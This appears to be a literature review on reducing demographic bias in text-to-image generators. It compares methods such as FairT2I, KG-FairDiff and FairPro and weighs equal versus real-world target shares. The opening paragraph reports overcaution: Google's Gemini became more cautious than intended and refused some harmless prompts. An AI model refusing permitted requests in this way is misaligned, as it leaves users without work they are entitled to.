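Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the company's mistakes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had not made exceptions for prompts where a range is wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan writes that someone who asks for football players may well want variety, but "a Black teacher in a classroom" or a historical scene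 should come out as requested.

The episode involved tuning a finished product built on Google's Imagen 2 generator, not learned embeddings. Raghavan doesn't explain whether Google had changed the model's weights, its instructions or the users' prompts, so the failure isn't evidence for choosing learned embeddings over fine-tuning, or the reverse. Any method that treats all prompts alike could fail in the same way.

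### What variety costs in historical accuracy

In *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of error in DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0. They used GPT-4o and Wikipedia to compile 756 cases, each giving a historical event, a type of participant, and the racial groups or sexes that took part. Two people checked 130 cases and found about 93% of the labels correct. The researchers then used FairFace to label the faces in the generated images.

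Without a request for variety in the prompt, DALL-E 3's pictures showed an average of 1.3 more racial groups than had taken part in the event. Adding one raised the excess to between 2.0 and 2.2, depending on the wording, and lowered accuracy on which groups were present from 64.9% to about 56.5%. FairFace's errors probably inflate all the excess figures, because one mislabelled face is enough to add a group, but those errors can't easily explain the increase.

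The remedy was to have a language model extract facts about the participants from Wikipedia passages and add them to the image prompt. Accuracy then rose to about 69% even though the prompt still requested variety, which was better than DALL-E 3 achieved without that request. Switching off debiasing for historical prompts would therefore only bring back the generator's usual mistakes.

### Popes, kings and blacksmiths

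Fu and colleagues tested FairImagen on "a middle ages blacksmith", "the Pope" and "the King of France". It still drew mostly men, while hard prompts added some women. They conclude that FairImagen preserves gender when the context justifies it.

Weaker steering explains the result at least as well. FairImagen has no step that examines the context. It applies the same projection to every prompt and draws its noise from the same values, so a shift that is large enough to produce a female firefighter may be too small to produce a female pope. Most of the other methods also kept drawing men for these prompts, including some that had barely changed the balance for ordinary professions. On ordinary professions, too, FairImagen changed the balance less than hard prompts did.

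The strength of a generator's association is also a poor guide to whether it is justified. In the images Vandewiele and colleagues labelled by hand, nurses were as uniformly female as popes are male.

A fairer test would increase FairImagen's noise until it balanced the most stereotyped professions, and then check whether images of popes still showed men. Fu and colleagues varied the noise this way only for firefighters. They also acknowledge that the method may distort the meaning of prompts with strong cultural or historical ties, which weakens the idea that it distinguishes such prompts from others.

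### Asking a language model what the prompt leaves open

A language model can at least use facts about the world. Sakurai and Sato (2025), in *FairT2I*, an earlier version of their work with Koyama, describe the generator's output as a mixture:

p(x | y) = Σ_z p(z | y) · p(x | z, y)

For a prompt y, an ordinary generator has its own distribution over groups z, p(z | y), which may be 95% men for "firefighter". FairT2I replaces this with a chosen distribution. A language model lists the attributes that the prompt leaves open and the possible values of each. For every image, FairT2I picks values at random from the chosen distribution and adds them to the prompt as text, such as "gender: non-binary".

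The chosen distribution can be equal shares, employment statistics or something in between. If r_z is the real share of group z, the program uses

p(z | y) ∝ r_z^(1/T)

If a workforce is split 90–10, T = 1 keeps that split, T = 2 gives 75–25, and T = 4 gives about 63–37. The shares approach equality as T grows. Sakurai and Sato tested only equal shares. When GPT-4o made the lists, 20 people rated the diversity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's pictures of professions at 3.92 out of 5, up from 2.79. Their rating of how well the images matched the prompt fell from 4.08 to 3.79.

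The method depends heavily on the list. When DeepSeek-V3 made the lists instead, it gave only one gender for 35 of 131 occupations, and the program doesn't vary an attribute with only one value. At least 94% of the nurses were still women, the same as without the method. GPT-4o made the opposite mistake with the prompt "inspiration", listing gender, race and age although the prompt doesn't mention a person. The images no longer matched the prompt. Sakurai and Sato blame the example in their instructions, which used those same attributes.

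A language model can treat "nurse" as female because of the same stereotype that the image generator learned. A person can easily read and correct a flawed list, but can see the limits of a demographic direction only in the generated images.

### Checking the rewritten prompt

In *KG-FairDiff*, GPT-4o rewrites the prompt with the help of stored facts, then scores each new version for bias, inclusiveness and cultural fit. The program accepts a version if it scores at least 0.75 out of 1 and its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.80 to the original prompt's. Otherwise GPT-4o tries again. GPT-4o has instructions to keep any group the user named and vary only the other attributes.

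This check is limited because the same model writes and scores the prompt, and nobody has tested whether its scores predict the balance of the images. The similarity threshold may not protect historical facts either, because "a female pope" is still close in meaning to "a pope". In the published algorithm, the program also uses the fifth and last version of the prompt even if it fails the check.

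On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, rewriting the prompts lowered average gender bias per prompt from 0.27 to 0.21 but raised bias over the whole set of images from 0.04 to 0.18, or roughly two people of one sex for each of the other. Male-dominated and female-dominated jobs had nearly cancelled out before the rewriting, so it must have moved more people towards one sex than towards the other. On Gemini 3 Pro, gender bias per prompt fell from 0.23 to 0.01, but the combinations of race and gender became less balanced. *KG-FairDiff* attributes such failures partly to conflicts with the generators' own diversity filters.

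### Generators with a language model inside

Some newer generators use a language model as their text encoder. Qwen-Image uses Qwen2.5-VL, and SANA 1.5 uses Gemma 2. The developer supplies a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions (for example, to fill in colours and positions) that the language model processes along with the user's words. The prompt embedding therefore depends on both.

Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, used 1,024 prompts to compare four generators that use language models with four that use CLIP or T5. The generators with language models followed prompts more closely but were more biased, and Qwen-Image was the most biased. The generators also differ in their training images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the language model.

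Changing the system prompt within one generator is a cleaner test. The table gives average bias across gender, age, ethnicity and appearance for plain occupation prompts. A score of 0 means equal shares, and 1 means everyone belongs to one group.

| Intervention | Qwen-Image | SANA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed request for fairness in the system prompt | 0.880 | 0.872 |
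| Rewriting the user's prompt instead | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

Removing the system prompt hardly helped, so the default instructions can't be the main source of the bias. Adding a fixed request for fairness made both generators slightly worse. Park and colleagues' remedy, FairPro, uses the generator's own language model to identify stereotypes a particular prompt might trigger and write a new system prompt for it. FairPro adds 5% to Qwen-Image's running time and 23% to SANA's.

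FairPro still left most of the bias in place. Across all prompts, the gender score fell from 0.925 to 0.816 on Qwen-Image and from 0.906 to 0.771 on SANA. These scores use three gender categories, so an equal split of men and women would still score about 0.5 if no one fell into the third. On that assumption, Qwen-Image went from about a 95–5 split to 87–13, and SANA from 94–6 to 84–16. The age score barely changed. FairPro influences how the language model interprets the prompt but, unlike FairT2I, doesn't assign a group to each image.

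The study also shows why a program shouldn't skip prompts that name a group. When a prompt named one attribute, bias in the others was higher. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. Here the user has specified sex but not race or age, and FairPro tries to vary only those two.

Learned embeddings made for CLIP are hard to transfer to these generators. ITI-GEN's tokens would need retraining with a different loss, because the present one relies on CLIP's shared space for text and images. Shen and colleagues' loss on finished images could supply the training signal instead, but it would require much more computation. Demographic directions should be easier to transfer, since computing them requires only text.

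A token or direction found under one system prompt might work differently under another, and FairPro generates a new system prompt for every user prompt. Park and colleagues didn't test learned tokens, so how much this matters is unknown.

### Equal shares, real-world shares or the user's choice

Even when a program correctly identifies what a prompt leaves open, someone has to choose the proportions. ITI-GEN and Shen and colleagues' fine-tuning can both target any ratio. *FairGen* (2025), another debiasing method, leaves "fair distribution" undefined because what is fair may depend on the use.

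The choice of target proportions can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same images. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) grouped occupations by the share of their workers in Finland who are women, then counted the women in images from two commercial generators.

| Occupations in Finland | Women in Ideogram's images | Women in DALL-E 3's images |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% women | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Mostly women | 64.8% | 8.9% |
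| Balanced | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| Mostly men | 34.8% | 0% |
| Under 10% women | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Measured against Finnish statistics, Ideogram did well in every row, while DALL-E 3 greatly under-represented women in most of them. If the target is instead equal shares of women and men, DALL-E 3's 46.8% in the first row is almost perfect and Ideogram's 98.3% is extremely biased.

The main argument for equal shares is that pictures influence who people think can do a job. In *Imagen 3* (2024), the report on a later generator, Google says it wants images to reflect that "anyone can be a doctor or a nurse". The argument has some experimental support. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki found that people who saw a more varied set of six generated images then gave less biased answers to questions than people who saw no images.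 But the experiments measured answers given right after viewing, and didn't compare equal shares with real-world ones.

Equal shares also depend on the choice of categories. GPT-4o listed male, female and non-binary for 109 of FairT2I's 131 occupations, so equal shares meant a third each. Splitting one racial category into two gives that group two shares of the images instead of one. Equal shares will also mislead a reader who takes the images as information about the workforce.

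Matching real-world shares avoids that false impression and would often make generators less biased than they are now. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) found that Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 all exaggerated the gender and racial gaps in US labour statistics. The same paper warns that the statistics may themselves contain the bias people are trying to correct. Sakurai and Sato likewise point to discrimination and unequal access to education. Shares also differ between countries, and prompts rarely specify a country.

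For some prompts, suitable statistics don't exist, or using the available ones would be harmful. In *Who Defines Fairness?*, Nizam and Davis (2026) refuse to use arrest records for "a person suspected of a crime", because those records partly reflect how the police operate. They aim for equal shares of skin tones instead, and do the same for prompts about poverty and for "a smiling person".

Real-world shares also work poorly in small batches. If women hold 10% of the jobs in an occupation, a user who generates four independent pictures has a 66% chance of seeing no women. The proportions may be accurate over thousands of images, but most users would still see the stereotype. With equal shares, the chance of seeing no women is 6%.

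The remaining option is to let the user choose the target. Nizam and Davis's system accepts equal shares, national or global statistics, or any other distribution. GPT-4o looks up the statistics and gives its sources and a confidence level. The program then writes a hard prompt for each group and divides the images among the groups in the target proportions. It also records the target, so anyone can later compare it with the images. That comparison is difficult for real-world targets because labour statistics use racial categories, while Nizam and Davis measure skin tone.

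To measure how far the images were from equal shares of light, medium and dark skin, they summed the squared differences between each share and one third. On a photorealistic variant of Stable Diffusion, their method reduced this error from 0.129 to 0.030, while ITI-GEN raised it to 0.335 by generating mostly people with dark skin. They attribute this to generators responding more strongly to words for dark skin than to words for light skin. But ITI-GEN learns skin tones from pictures, so this doesn't explain its result. The result also conflicts with the near-perfect balance that Zhang and colleagues measured. The choice of skin-tone categories could explain part of the conflict, because a perfect split between pale and dark skin, with nothing in between, would score 0.167 here, worse than the 0.129 without any intervention.

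Letting users set the proportions also makes it easier to exclude a group. In a stress test, Nizam and Davis requested that 80% of people in high-status jobs be Black, and 86% of the 50 images showed people with the darkest skin type. They acknowledge that the same setting could remove a group entirely.

Even if users can choose the proportions, a default is still needed, because many won't choose. I think equal shares are the better default for neutral prompts about the present day, since they require no statistics and are visible even in a handful of images. Someone illustrating an article about the nursing workforce has a good reason to want real-world shares, and should be able to ask for them.
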